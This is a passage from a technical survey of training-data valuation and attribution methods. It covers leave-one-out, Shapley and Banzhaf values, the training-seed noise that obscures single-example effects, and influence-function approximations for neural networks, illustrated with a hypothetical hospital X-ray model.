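All three matching X-rays have a value of zero in the leave-one-out column because each has a substitute. This limitation also matters for many models other than nearest neighbours.

The last column uses a utility from Wang and Jia's *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"* (2023). They point out that the original utility divides by K even when the set has fewer than K examples, which understates how well a model with very few examples does. A single matching X-ray would score 1/3, although a model with only that X-ray would give the right answer a probability of 1. Their version divides by the number of neighbours available and gives the empty set the accuracy of a random guess, here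 1/2. The fifth X-ray's value then drops from 0 to −0.225, only because of its effect on sets of fewer than three X-rays. The leave-one-out values don't change, since sets of four and five X-rays score the same under both versions. In Wang and Jia's tests, the revised Shapley values were better at finding mislabelled examples on most data sets.

With many validation examples, a training example's value is the average of its values across all of them. For each validation example, the Shapley recursion needs a full sort of the training data, while leave-one-out needs only the K + 1 nearest training examples. Jia and colleagues ran their methods on up to 10 million training examples.

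Leave-one-out stays easy to compute if nearer neighbours have more weight in the vote, since there are still only K removals to check per validation example. The Shapley value becomes much harder to compute. The original exact method for weighted votes goes through every possible set of K nearest neighbours, about 8 trillion sets with 1,000 records and K = 5. *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (2026) reduces the running time so that, after sorting, it grows linearly with the number of records and polynomially with K.

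These values are exact for a nearest-neighbour model. People often use them as a proxy for the values of a neural network, measuring distances between features from a pretrained network. Wu and colleagues note that this network must have been trained on a different data set. Otherwise its features reflect the records being valued even after those records are removed.

Leave-one-out cross-validation also has a shortcut for k-nearest-neighbour regression. Kanagawa (2024) shows in *Fast Computation of Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for k-NN Regression* that a point's residual when it is left out of a model that averages k neighbours is (k + 1)/k times its ordinary residual in a model that averages k + 1. This matches the regression formula, because each training point is its own nearest neighbour and so has a weight, or leverage, of 1/(k + 1) in its own prediction. The result requires that no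 two distances tie. On data with many duplicate values, Kanagawa found that the shortcut overestimated the error when k was small.

### Support vector machines

A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a margin as possible between them. The boundary depends only on the support vectors, which are the training examples on the edge of the margin, inside it or on the wrong side. *LOSDD* (2022) states as a theorem that the old solution is still optimal after the removal of an example that isn't a support vector, so such an example has a leave-one-out value of exactly zero under any utility. If 150 of 1,000 patients are support vectors, 151 trainings are enough instead of 1,001. As with ridge regression, this assumes that the balance between the margin and the errors doesn't depend on the number of examples.

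### Learners that take examples one at a time

Some algorithms read the training data once and update the model after each example. A naive Bayes classifier, for example, counts how often each symptom occurs with each diagnosis, so removing a patient means subtracting that patient's counts. Most algorithms cannot undo an update this way. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2015), in *Fast Cross-Validation for Incremental Learning*, avoid having to undo updates by sharing computation between the n nearly identical training runs.

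With eight examples, training the eight leave-one-out models separately takes 8 × 7 = 56 updates. The shared version starts with two copies of an empty model. One is trained on examples 5 to 8 and is used for leaving out each of examples 1 to 4. The other is trained on examples 1 to 4 and is used for leaving out each of examples 5 to 8. The first copy then splits into two branches, one trained on examples 3 and 4 and the other on 1 and 2. The branch trained on 3 and 4 splits again, and the copy that is then trained on example 2 has been trained on everything except example 1. Each of the three rounds of splitting takes eight updates across all branches, so the total is 24. One more update, on example 1, turns the model that lacks it into the full model needed for U(D).

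For n examples, the method makes about n log₂ n updates, which for 1,000 examples is roughly 10,000 instead of 999,000. It has to save a model at each level so that it can go back and take the other branch, but that is only about 10 models for 1,000 examples. Joulani and colleagues timed the method on 581,012 records of forest cover, with a linear support vector machine trained in a single pass. Leave-one-out cross-validation took about 20 seconds, while the standard method took about 124 seconds on only 10,000 of the records. Valuation would take longer, because each of the 581,012 models would have to classify the whole validation set instead of one omitted record.

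The results are exact only if the order of the examples makes no difference to the model. In the example above, the model without example 1 is trained on 5 to 8, then 3 and 4, then 2, while the model without example 8 is trained on 1 to 4, then 5 and 6, then 7. If the algorithm is sensitive to order, some of the difference between two models comes from the order and not from the missing example.

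Joulani and colleagues show that the order of the examples has only a small effect on cross-validation. For the support vector machine, they guarantee that the expected gap caused by the order is at most proportional to log(n)/n, which is negligible next to an error rate of about 31%. The guarantee is less useful for valuation, because if the value of a typical record shrinks as 1/n, order effects within the bound could still be larger than the values themselves. The method also doesn't carry over to algorithms that go through the data many times, as neural network training usually does, since there is no clear way to add one more example at the end without going through the others again.

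## Can one example's effect be told apart from training noise?

For a neural network, a single leave-one-out comparison rarely shows what one ordinary example contributes, because two training runs on the same data usually differ by more than the example's effect. Averaging over many runs recovers the effect, but it can take an enormous number of them.

*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) lists several causes of differences between runs: the initial weights, the order in which batches of examples arrive, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. The seed fixes all of these. A neural network's loss has many low points, and different random choices lead to different ones, so two models trained on the same 1,000 patients can disagree about some X-rays.

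An example's own effect also shrinks as the data set grows. Covert, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning*, measured how quickly. They took individual examples from three data sets (particle physics measurements, photographs and film reviews), added each one to many random training sets of 100 to 1,000 examples, and averaged the improvement in test loss. For an example z and training sets of size k, the average contribution closely followed

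$$\psi_k(z) \approx \frac{c(z)}{k^{\alpha(z)}},$$

where c and α differ from example to example. The formula explained more than 90% of the variation for logistic regression, support vector machines and small neural networks, and α was most often between 1 and 1.5. An exponent above 1 is what the usual learning curve implies. If the loss falls towards its floor as b/k^λ, one more example lowers it by about bλ/k^(λ+1) on average.

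With α = 1, ten times as much data makes an example's effect ten times smaller, and with α = 1.5 it becomes 32 times smaller. These effects are averages over many training sets. The same example often improved the model trained on one set and harmed the model trained on another of the same size, so Covert and colleagues needed 1,000 samples at each size for logistic regression and 5,000 for the other two models. They tested only simple models on small data sets, and their predictions of an example's effect became less accurate beyond about 2,500 examples, so the formula is only a rough guide for larger data sets.

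### How many runs would it take?

Suppose the pneumonia model's accuracy varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, and one patient's record raises it by 0.001 points on average. With 1,000 validation X-rays, this is one more correct answer in every 100 trainings. To detect the effect, the hospital trains r models with the record and r without it, and compares the average accuracies. The standard error of the difference is 0.3 × √(2/r). For an 80% chance of detecting the effect with a test at the 5% level, the effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors, so

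$$r = 2 \times 2.8^2 \times \left(\frac{0.3}{0.001}\right)^2 \approx 1.4 \text{ million}.$$

At one minute per training, the two groups together would take more than five years, for one record.

The number of runs needed grows with the square of the ratio of noise to effect. A record worth 0.1 points would need only about 140 runs in each group. If the noise stays the same and α = 1, ten times as much data requires a hundred times as many runs per record. Whole hospitals are much easier to score. Hospital C's value of −4 points is about nine times the standard error of a single comparison, so two training runs would be enough to show that C does harm.

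### Rankings that change with the seed

In 2022, Wang and Jia measured how much training noise affects data values. Using a neural network's accuracy as the utility, they scored CIFAR-10 images five times, changing only the training seed. The average rank correlation between runs, which would be 1 for identical rankings, was about 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.856 for the Banzhaf value.

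When images were ranked by leave-one-out or Shapley values, fewer than 10% of those in the top half stayed there in all five runs. Random rankings would keep about 6% there. The scores of deliberately mislabelled images overlapped heavily with those of clean ones.

This result shows that one run per image is far too few. The images may still have effects, since real effects much smaller than the noise would also give a correlation near zero.

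Wang and Jia explain the difference between the three values with a quantity they call the safety margin. They consider pairs of examples, i and j, where at every set size, adding i raises the utility by at least τ more, on average, than adding j to the same sets. The safety margin is the smallest total error in the utilities that can make the values of such a pair tie or swap places. The total error is the square root of the summed squared errors in U(S) over all 2ⁿ sets.

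The safety margin is τ for leave-one-out and

$$\tau \cdot 2^{n/2-1}$$

for the Banzhaf value, which is the largest of any semivalue. The Shapley value's margin is between the two. With 1,000 examples, the Banzhaf margin is larger than the leave-one-out margin by a factor with 151 digits.

Most of this factor comes from how the errors are added up. For example, hospital A's data are worth 2 points more than hospital B's, both alone (70 against 68) and together with C's (76 against 74), so τ is 2. The leave-one-out values of A and B, 6 and 4, differ only because of the 76 and the 74. If errors lower the 76 by 1 point and raise the 74 by 1 point, both scores become 75, and A and B tie.

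The Banzhaf values are 14.5 for A and 12.5 for B. Their difference is the average of the two gaps, so it is also 2. To make A and B tie, all four scores have to be wrong, but again by only 1 point each. The total error is √4 = 2 points, compared with √2 = 1.41 for leave-one-out. (The published formulas give 2.83 and 2. Both are too large by a factor of √2 here, which leaves the ratio between them unchanged.)

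The same holds for any number of examples. The gap between two examples' values under any semivalue is a weighted average of their gaps at each set size, so it is at least τ. If every score can be wrong by the same amount in the worst direction, an error of τ/2 is enough to close a gap of τ, whether the value is leave-one-out, Shapley or Banzhaf. For the Banzhaf value, these errors have to occur in half of all possible sets at once. The margin is huge because the total error counts all of them, but each score needs the same accuracy as it does for the other values.

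Wang and Jia defend a worst-case measure by arguing that the distribution of training noise is hard to work out even for linear regression with one variable and a random starting point. They add that software bugs or deliberate attacks can make scores wrong. But an attacker who could shift every score by τ/2 would defeat the Banzhaf value as easily as leave-one-out. Wang and Jia acknowledge that the worst-case assumption may be too strong when the source of the noise is known.

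Errors from different seeds are independent rather than adversarial, so they tend to cancel in an average. The Banzhaf value has an advantage here because its estimator uses every training run for every image. With m runs and seed noise of σ, the noise in the gap between two images' values has a standard deviation of σ√(8/m). For σ = 0.3 points and the 50,000 runs that Wang and Jia used to value 2,000 images, that is about 0.004 points. With the same 50,000 runs, leave-one-out could train 25 times without each image, and the noise in the gap would be 0.085 points, about 22 times as much.

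The comparison slightly favors the Banzhaf value because it doesn't count the variation added by randomly choosing sets. But the Banzhaf value's effects are easier to detect because its typical set holds only half the data. By the scaling formula, an example adds 2 to 2.8 times as much to half the data as to all of it.

The stable ranking, however, measures something different from leave-one-out, since the examples that help a small data set most aren't always the ones that help a large one. Covert and colleagues chose 20 photographs for their predicted contribution to sets of 100. Adding them to 100 others raised accuracy by 3.28 points on average. Adding photographs chosen the same way to 1,000 others raised it by only 0.05 points, compared with 0.17 points for photographs chosen for sets of 1,000 and 0.04 for random ones. The Banzhaf and leave-one-out rankings should be more alike, because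 half the data and all of it differ twofold in size rather than tenfold, but a stable Banzhaf ranking is still not a stable estimate of the leave-one-out ranking.

### Averaging over seeds

If the noise is the problem, the obvious remedy is to average it away. The expected leave-one-out value is

$$\bar v(i) = \mathbb{E}[U(D)] - \mathbb{E}[U(D \setminus \{i\})],$$

where each average is over seeds. It describes what removing the example does to training in general, where an ordinary leave-one-out value describes the difference between two particular models. Wang and Jia considered defining the utility as an average over seeds, but turned to the Banzhaf value because repeated training is so expensive.

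Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". Earlier researchers had found that influence functions, which estimate without retraining how removing an example would change a model, predicted the results of leave-one-out retraining poorly. They had concluded that influence functions don't work for neural networks. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that even a perfect estimate would do badly in this test if the differences between retrained models were mostly noise.

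To check this, they trained a small neural network to predict the strength of concrete from eight measurements, removed single examples, and retrained with many seeds. They compared the retrained models' output for one test mixture with the output that unrolled differentiation predicted. This method follows the training step by step and calculates how the final weights would change if one example counted slightly less.

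Mlodozeniec and colleagues found almost no correlation between predicted and actual outputs for individual runs. When they averaged both over seeds, the correlation rose steadily and approached 0.9 with hundreds of seeds, although the differences between the averages were tiny compared with the spread of the runs. The predictions used no retraining without the removed examples, so the agreement is hard to explain unless both methods were measuring a real effect.

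The experiment used one small network and a data set of about 1,000 records, and it measured effects on one prediction instead of overall performance. Even at this scale, testing each of 1,000 examples with 300 seeds would take 300,000 training runs. The experiment establishes whether there is a signal, but it doesn't make leave-one-out retraining practical for larger models.

An example can also affect models in ways that an average doesn't show. In a one-variable regression that Mlodozeniec and colleagues constructed, removing one example hardly changed the average prediction but made models trained with different seeds disagree much more. The example's expected leave-one-out value would be modest, but the example would still matter to anyone who trains only one model. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also removed random tenths of the concrete data and ranked the removals once by their effect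 on the average prediction and once by their effect on the prediction's variance. Only 8% of the removals in the top tenth of one ranking were in the top tenth of the other.

### Pairing the seeds

The hospital can reduce the number of runs by using the same seeds with and without the record. Each pair of models then starts from the same weights and goes through the other 999 patients in the same order. If a seed gives an unusually good start, both models benefit, and the advantage cancels when the hospital subtracts their accuracies. If the correlation between the two accuracies in a pair is ρ, the variance of their difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ), compared with 2σ² for independent seeds, and the number of runs needed falls in the same proportion.

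| Correlation within a pair | Pairs needed to detect 0.001 points |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent seeds) | 1,400,000 |
| 0.5 | 710,000 |
| 0.9 | 140,000 |
| 0.99 | 14,000 |

Pairing doesn't change what the hospital is estimating, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. However, the same seed can produce a completely different order when a program shuffles 999 records instead of 1,000, so it is better to shuffle all 1,000 and skip the removed one.

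Sharing a seed cancels only part of the noise. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, note that a seed can affect a model's output through both an offset that is the same for any training data and a component that varies with the data. Sharing the seed removes only the offset. If a small change early in training grows until the two models are very different, most of the noise is in the second component and ρ is low. Mlodozeniec and colleagues used independent seeds throughout, so pairing isn't necessary to recover the signal, though it may reduce the compute needed.

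### Removing half the data instead

Researchers often avoid single removals when they test an attribution method against retraining. Their standard test is the linear datamodeling score, which Wang and colleagues compute as follows.

1. Draw 100 random subsets, each with half of the training examples.
2. Train several models with different seeds on each subset, and average their outputs for one test example.
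3. For each subset, add up the attribution method's scores for the examples in it. The total is the method's prediction of how that subset affects the output.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predictions and the averaged outputs across the 100 subsets.
5. Repeat for other test examples, and average the correlations.

A perfect ranking of the subsets scores 1. The improved influence functions that Wang and colleagues tested typically scored about 0.5, or 0.6 when they averaged the scores from several models. The test still takes a lot of compute, and for the language model GPT-2 they had to fine-tune 1,000 models.

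Removing half the data helps because the effects of many examples add up. If the effects simply add, the differences between random halves of 50,000 examples are about 112 times as large as the differences between single examples (half the square root of 50,000). The test makes the same assumption in step 3 by treating a group's effect as the sum of its members' scores. Because the test measures effects when training on half the data, a method can score well even if its individual scores don't match the leave-one-out values on the full data set.

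Even with half the data removed, training noise lowers the score. Suppose λ is the ratio of the variance between seeds to the variance between subsets, and each subset gets R seeds. Vary and colleagues use a formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904 for measurement error:

$$\text{measured correlation} = \frac{\text{true correlation}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}.$$

They estimated λ for three tasks. The last two columns of the table apply the formula to a method whose true correlation is 1.

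| Task | Noise-to-signal ratio λ | Perfect method, 1 seed | Perfect method, 5 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs (CIFAR-10) | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Matching questions to answers (QNLI) | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Predicting text (WikiText-2) | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

With five seeds, a common choice, even a perfect method would score only 0.77 on CIFAR-10. Much of the difference in noise probably comes from the photograph models starting from random weights, while the models for the two language tasks start from the same pretrained network in every run.

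Vary and colleagues correct the score by measuring the noise. They train at least two models on each subset and estimate the noise variance from the spread between models trained on the same subset. They then divide this variance by the number of models per subset, subtract the result from the variance of the averaged outputs across subsets, and recalculate the correlation. With two seeds per subset, they could estimate the standard five-seed score just as accurately with 2 to 5 times fewer trainings. They could also estimate the noise-free score, with an error bound that falls as one over the square root of the number of trainings, compared with one over the cube root for plain averaging.

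The correction recovers the strength of a correlation across many subsets, but not the effect of any particular subset or single example. The three ratios apply only to random halves of the data. If effects add and the noise stays the same, the ratio for single removals is n/4 times as large, because the variance between random halves is n/4 times the variance between single examples. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, this gives a ratio of about 43,000. By Spearman's formula, measured leave-one-out effects would then need about 180,000 seeds per image to reach a correlation of 0.9 with the true effects.

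The same calculation for 1,000 examples and a ratio of 0.39 gives about 400 seeds, which agrees with the hundreds that Mlodozeniec and colleagues needed for concrete. Both figures are probably too low, since an example adds less to the full data set than to half of it.

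## How is leave-one-out approximated for neural networks?

The usual shortcut is to train the network once and calculate how its validation loss would change if one training example counted slightly less. Influence functions calculate this from the finished model alone, while newer methods follow the whole training run. Both avoid retraining the network once per example, as leave-one-out requires, or training it thousands of times, as subset-based estimates require. But leaving an example out is a bigger change than counting it slightly less, and neural networks rarely meet the assumptions behind the calculation, so the estimates can be far off.

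### The influence function

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s to study how much a fitted model depends on single observations. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought them into modern machine learning. The derivation starts from a model whose parameters θ minimise the total training loss, the sum of the losses ℓⱼ(θ) on the individual records. Now change the weight of patient i's record by a small amount ε, so that the total becomes

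$$\sum_{j} \ell_j(\theta) + \varepsilon\, \ell_i(\theta).$$

With ε = 0 nothing changes, and with ε = −1 the record is gone.

One step of Newton's method estimates where the new minimum lies. The method replaces the loss near the current point with a quadratic bowl of the same slope and curvature, and jumps to the bottom of the bowl. The old total has zero slope at θ, because θ minimises it, so the slope of the new total is εgᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient of patient i's loss. The curvature is H + εHᵢ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the old total (the Hessian) and Hᵢ is patient i's part of it. The step is

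$$\Delta\theta = -\varepsilon\,(H + \varepsilon H_i)^{-1} g_i \approx -\varepsilon\, H^{-1} g_i.$$

The approximation ignores εHᵢ, which is harmless while ε is tiny. The influence function then extends this straight line all the way to ε = −1, which gives a parameter change of H⁻¹gᵢ. Multiplying by the gradient of the average validation loss, g_val, turns the parameter change into a change in validation loss:

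$$v(i) \approx g_{\text{val}}^\top H^{-1} g_i.$$

This estimates the leave-one-out value when the utility is the negative of the validation loss. If we ignore curvature, the estimate is positive when gᵢ and g_val point in similar directions, because a training step that fits patient i then also improves the validation predictions. The inverse curvature matrix gives more influence to records that move the parameters in a direction the other records barely constrain.

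The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, where the gradient of the original total loss is zero. It also assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction, so that H has an inverse, and that there is only one minimum, so that retraining from scratch would end up in the same place. Finally, removing one record must change the model little enough for the linear approximation to hold.

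### A check on three points

A regression line through the origin, fitted to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 4), satisfies every assumption except the last. Its slope is 1.214, and removing the third point changes it to exactly 1, a difference of −0.214. For least squares, the estimated change H⁻¹gᵢ is −xᵢeᵢ/A, where eᵢ is the residual and A is the sum of x² over all the points. For the third point this is −3 × 0.357/14 = −0.077, about a third of the true change.

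The estimate is the exact least-squares formula without the factor 1/(1 − h), which comes from the term εHᵢ. The third point contributes 9 of the 14 units of curvature, so removing it leaves 5. Dividing by 5 instead of 14 gives the correct −0.214.

The influence function's estimate of the value also approximates the validation loss as a straight line. On the validation point at x = 2 and y = 2, the third point's true value is −0.184, and the influence function gives 1.714 × (−0.077) = −0.131. The relative error is smaller than for the slope change only because two errors partly cancel. With the correct slope change, the straight line would give −0.367, twice the true value.

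Three points are an extreme case, but the error depends on how many parameters the model has for each record. A linear model with 100 parameters, 10,000 records and no penalty has an average leverage of 0.01, and the missing factor hardly matters. With 5,000 parameters the average is 0.5, and a typical estimate is half the true change. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, put the factor back by taking the full Newton step for each record. In logistic regression this means dividing by 1 − hᵢ, with

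$$h_i = \hat y_i (1-\hat y_i)\, x_i^\top H^{-1} x_i,$$

where ŷᵢ is the predicted probability. The result still isn't exact, because the curvature of a logistic model changes as its parameters move, but the remaining error is small. On five image, text and audio data sets, Rubinstein and Hopkins removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples and refitted a logistic regression. The ordinary influence function usually underestimated the effect, while the rescaled one agreed closely with refitting.

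### What it costs

Forming H and inverting it takes on the order of np² + p³ operations for n records and p parameters. With a million parameters, H has a trillion entries and fills about 4 terabytes. Koh and Liang avoid building H. They first solve for the vector s = H⁻¹g_val, then take the dot product of s with each record's gradient. Solving for s requires only products of H with a vector, and computing such a product for one record takes about as long as computing a gradient.

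One of the two solvers starts from the vector g_val. At each iteration, it multiplies the current estimate by one random record's curvature, subtracts the result from the estimate, and adds g_val. If the loss is scaled so that the curvature never exceeds 1, the estimates settle around H⁻¹g_val. For a logistic regression on 55,000 handwritten digits, 10 repeats of 5,000 iterations were enough, which is less than one pass through the data.

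This approach works well for data valuation because all n leave-one-out values concern the same quantity, the average validation loss, and can be computed from one s. Explaining many separate predictions requires a new s for each.

### From early success to "fragile"

On that digit model, Koh and Liang's estimates closely matched the changes in loss after actual retraining. They also used the method to trace errors to training examples in a model that predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital. The training data included 24 children under 10, 3 of whom were readmitted. Koh and Liang removed 20 children who were not readmitted, leaving 4 children, 3 of them readmitted. The model then misjudged many children in the test set. For one of these errors, the influence scores of the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as large as the next largest, although the model's coefficient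 for being a child did not stand out.

One test used a neural network that had 2,616 parameters and had not fully converged. The correlation between the estimated and actual changes from removing a training image was 0.86. But the test covered only the 100 most influential images, and it measured the actual changes by continuing training from the existing parameters instead of starting again. Both choices make agreement easier.

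Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested more networks in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. On a small data set of flower measurements they could compute H exactly, so any error came from the influence function itself. The rank correlation with retraining was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters like the one in ridge regression, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and greater depth also lowered it. They too retrained from the existing parameters, so these correlations are probably higher than retraining from scratch would give. On ImageNet, even the retraining results were noisy.

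### The question influence functions answer

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch to five sources. The first three change the question:

- Influence functions start from the trained parameters and look for a minimum nearby, whereas retraining from scratch can end in a different one.
- To make the curvature matrix invertible, people add a constant λ to its diagonal. This damping acts as a penalty on moving away from the current parameters.
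- Most networks stop training before they reach a minimum. If the hospital continued training without patient i, much of the change would come from the extra training.

The other two are calculation errors, one from the linear approximation and one from the approximate solver. Bae and colleagues measured all five in several kinds of network and found that the first three accounted for most of the mismatch.

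They then wrote down the problem that influence functions do approximate, and called its solution the proximal Bregman response function. With θₛ for the trained parameters, it is

$$\arg\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} D_j(\theta, \theta_s) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\,\ell_i(\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta-\theta_s\rVert^2.$$

The first term measures how far the predictions on the training data have moved from the trained model's predictions. For squared error, Dⱼ is the squared difference between the two predictions for record j. The second term falls as the loss on patient i's record rises, and the third is the damping. The problem is therefore to undo the fit to patient i's record while changing the model's other predictions and its parameters as little as possible.

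For the three-point regression with λ = 0, this gives a slope of exactly 1, the same as leaving the third point out, so the two questions have the same answer. Replacing the second term with a straight line gives the influence function's answer of −0.077 again. In neural networks, the two answers differ. The table lists the rank correlations that Bae and colleagues found between influence estimates and three possible targets, for networks that classify handwritten digits.

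| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained parameters | Proximal response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The last column supports their reading, but the first is weaker evidence than it looks. Bae and colleagues removed only 20 random examples, and with 20 points, a correlation below about 0.44 can't be distinguished from zero. They also retrained only once per removal, so the seed noise that Mlodozeniec and colleagues averaged away could have hidden a real relationship. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues still considered the reason for the fragility unclear.

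Bae and colleagues point out that the proximal response can be used to find mislabelled examples, since that doesn't require exact leave-one-out results. But a hospital that has to delete a patient's record and retrain its model needs to know what retraining will do.

Researchers have widely adopted the proximal response as the new target. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses it for language models, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) tests its estimates for groups of examples against the proximal response instead of the results of retraining. A high score on such a test shows that the estimates approximate the proximal response well, not that they agree with leave-one-out.

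### Removing an example from one training step

Influence functions use only the final parameters, so two identical records always get the same score, even if training used one on the first day and the other on the last. In *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) argue that this is wrong for large language models, which are often trained on each text only once. They instead use trajectory-specific leave-one-out, which Hara and colleagues introduced in 2019. It is the change in validation loss when an example is removed from one particular training step and every other step uses the same data as before.

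Suppose the network trains by gradient descent and example i appears at step s, with learning rate η. Skipping the example there leaves the parameters displaced by ηₛgᵢ. Each later step k multiplies the displacement by I − ηₖHₖ, where Hₖ is the curvature of the loss on that step's batch, because the later data pull the parameters back. After T steps, the change in validation loss is approximately

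$$\eta_s\; g_{\text{val}}^\top \left[\prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_k H_k)\right] g_i.$$

The three points can illustrate this. Suppose the slope starts at 0, the loss is half the squared error, the learning rate is 0.05, and training takes one step per point. If (3, 4) comes first, its step moves the slope from 0 to 0.6. The steps for (1, 1) and (2, 2) then multiply this contribution by 0.95 and 0.8, so skipping (3, 4) lowers the final slope by 0.456. If (3, 4) comes last, skipping it lowers the slope by 0.492. The formula is exact here because the loss is quadratic, and the two results differ only because of the order of the data.

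When an example appears in several passes through the data, adding up its effects from each step gives a first-order estimate of its full leave-one-out effect on that training run. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that these step-by-step effects approach the influence function's estimate with enough training, even if the loss is not convex. This helps explain why influence functions work for neural networks, but it gives less support for using them on a language model that passes through its data only once.

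To make the formula practical, Wang and colleagues compute every part except g_val in advance and store the result for each training example as a "data value embedding". Scoring the example for any test case then takes one dot product. They build the embeddings backwards from the last training step, approximating the curvature from gradients alone. Their derivation implies that an early text on, say, quantum computing keeps its influence only if few similar texts follow it.

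They applied this to Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1% of a large text collection. Estimated influence was high very briefly at the start, low for a long stretch, and then rose gradually until the end. In a separate test, choosing training batches carefully in only the first 4% of training gave about half the improvement of doing so throughout. This agrees with the estimated pattern, but the test measured the effect of choosing batches for their quality, not the accuracy of any single example's score.

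### Differentiating through the whole run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoid most of the approximations. They treat the training run as a function from the weights of the training examples to the final model's output, and compute its derivative exactly. After training, the algorithm goes through the training steps from last to first. At each step it reloads the network's state and the batch, computes how the example weights at that step affected the output, and carries the remaining sensitivity back to the previous step. Storing every state would take too much memory, so the algorithm keeps a few and recomputes the rest. In practice the whole procedure takes three to five times as long as training.

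A backward pass gives the effect of all n examples on one output, while a forward pass, which Mlodozeniec and colleagues use, gives the effect of one example on all outputs. Leave-one-out values need a backward pass, with the average validation loss as the output. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, note that a single backward pass can measure the effects on any weighted combination of predictions, so one pass gives the values of every training example. Their methods address the harder case of many separate predictions, which they estimate from a smaller number of well-chosen combinations.

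Ilyas and Engstrom fix all the randomness in training so that they can predict how one particular model would have changed. They tested the predictions with the linear datamodeling score, removing a random 1% of the training data instead of half and retraining with the same randomness. The score was 0.96 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, against 0.25 for earlier methods, and 0.97 for the language model Gemma-2B, where earlier methods did no better than chance. The predictions became less accurate as they removed more data, up to 20%, because the method is still a linear approximation.

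These tests removed hundreds of examples at a time, but they are also informative about single examples. Chen and colleagues show that if effects add up, the correlation over random subsets equals the correlation between the individual scores and the individual effects. Linear predictions should also be most accurate for the smallest changes.

The method requires training to be smooth, meaning a slightly larger change in an example's weight has a proportionally larger effect. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth, and even an exact derivative then predicts little about the effect of removing an example. One remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the scores then leave out the effect of the data used in those steps.

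The calculation gives the leave-one-out effect for one model, but Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging it over many seeds would give the expected leave-one-out value. If each seed takes as much compute as three to five trainings, 300 seeds would take the equivalent of 900 to 1,500 trainings, compared with about 300,000 for retraining without each of 1,000 examples with each seed.

### A direct test on GPT-2

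In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) compared influence scores with averaged leave-one-out retraining for GPT2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They trained it on 1,024 text sequences and chose 50 of these at random for removal before computing any scores. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the sequences and 50 models that each left out one of the chosen sequences, for a total of 2,550 runs. They paired the seeds between the full and leave-one-out runs, and removing a sequence left its batch one short without shifting the others.

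They then took 487 passages that the model had not trained on. For each passage, they averaged the change in loss over the seeds, ranked the 50 removals by this average, and compared the ranking with the influence scores, averaged over the same seeds. They tested two influence methods that compress gradients to save storage. The average rank correlation was 0.36 for an earlier method, LoGRA, and 0.40 for their own, LoRIF, which compresses further so that it can keep more dimensions.

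If scores and effects are roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.4 means that the scores put about 64% of pairs of sequences in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. This is good evidence that the scores contain information about leave-one-out effects, even for randomly chosen examples. But it doesn't justify paying a data supplier according to one sequence's score, or telling a patient that their record changed a particular prediction.

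The true agreement could be higher than the measured 0.40, because averages over 50 seeds still contain noise. If the noise were as large as the previous section's language-model ratio of 0.39 implies for single removals, even a perfect method would score only about 0.58, and the measured 0.40 would correspond to a true agreement of about 0.69. Pairing the seeds should have removed some of that noise, so the true agreement is probably between 0.40 and 0.69.

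The reported 95% interval for LoRIF, 0.385 to 0.408, is too narrow. Li and colleagues calculated it by resampling the passages, but all 487 passages share the same 50 removals. Removing a different 50 sequences could shift both methods' results by more than the interval suggests. Li and colleagues also test how well the scores rank effects on one passage at a time, but they don't report how well the scores rank effects on the average loss, which is what leave-one-out measures.

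The scores are more reliable for picking out groups at the extremes. Li and colleagues repeated the exercise on the full corpus of 232,585 text blocks, for ten passages and three seeds each. Removing the 1% of blocks that LoRIF scored highest for a passage raised the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on that passage by 2.9 on average, while removing the lowest-scoring 1% reduced it by 0.7. Both removals shortened training equally, so the difference comes from which blocks were removed.

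Li and colleagues also applied LoRIF to a model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million training examples, a scale at which repeated retraining is impractical. They checked the scores by training the model for one more step on the highest-scoring examples and measuring whether the answer in question became more likely. This tests the effect of seeing an example again, which can differ from the effect of never having seen it.

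## What does leave-one-out miss about a contribution?

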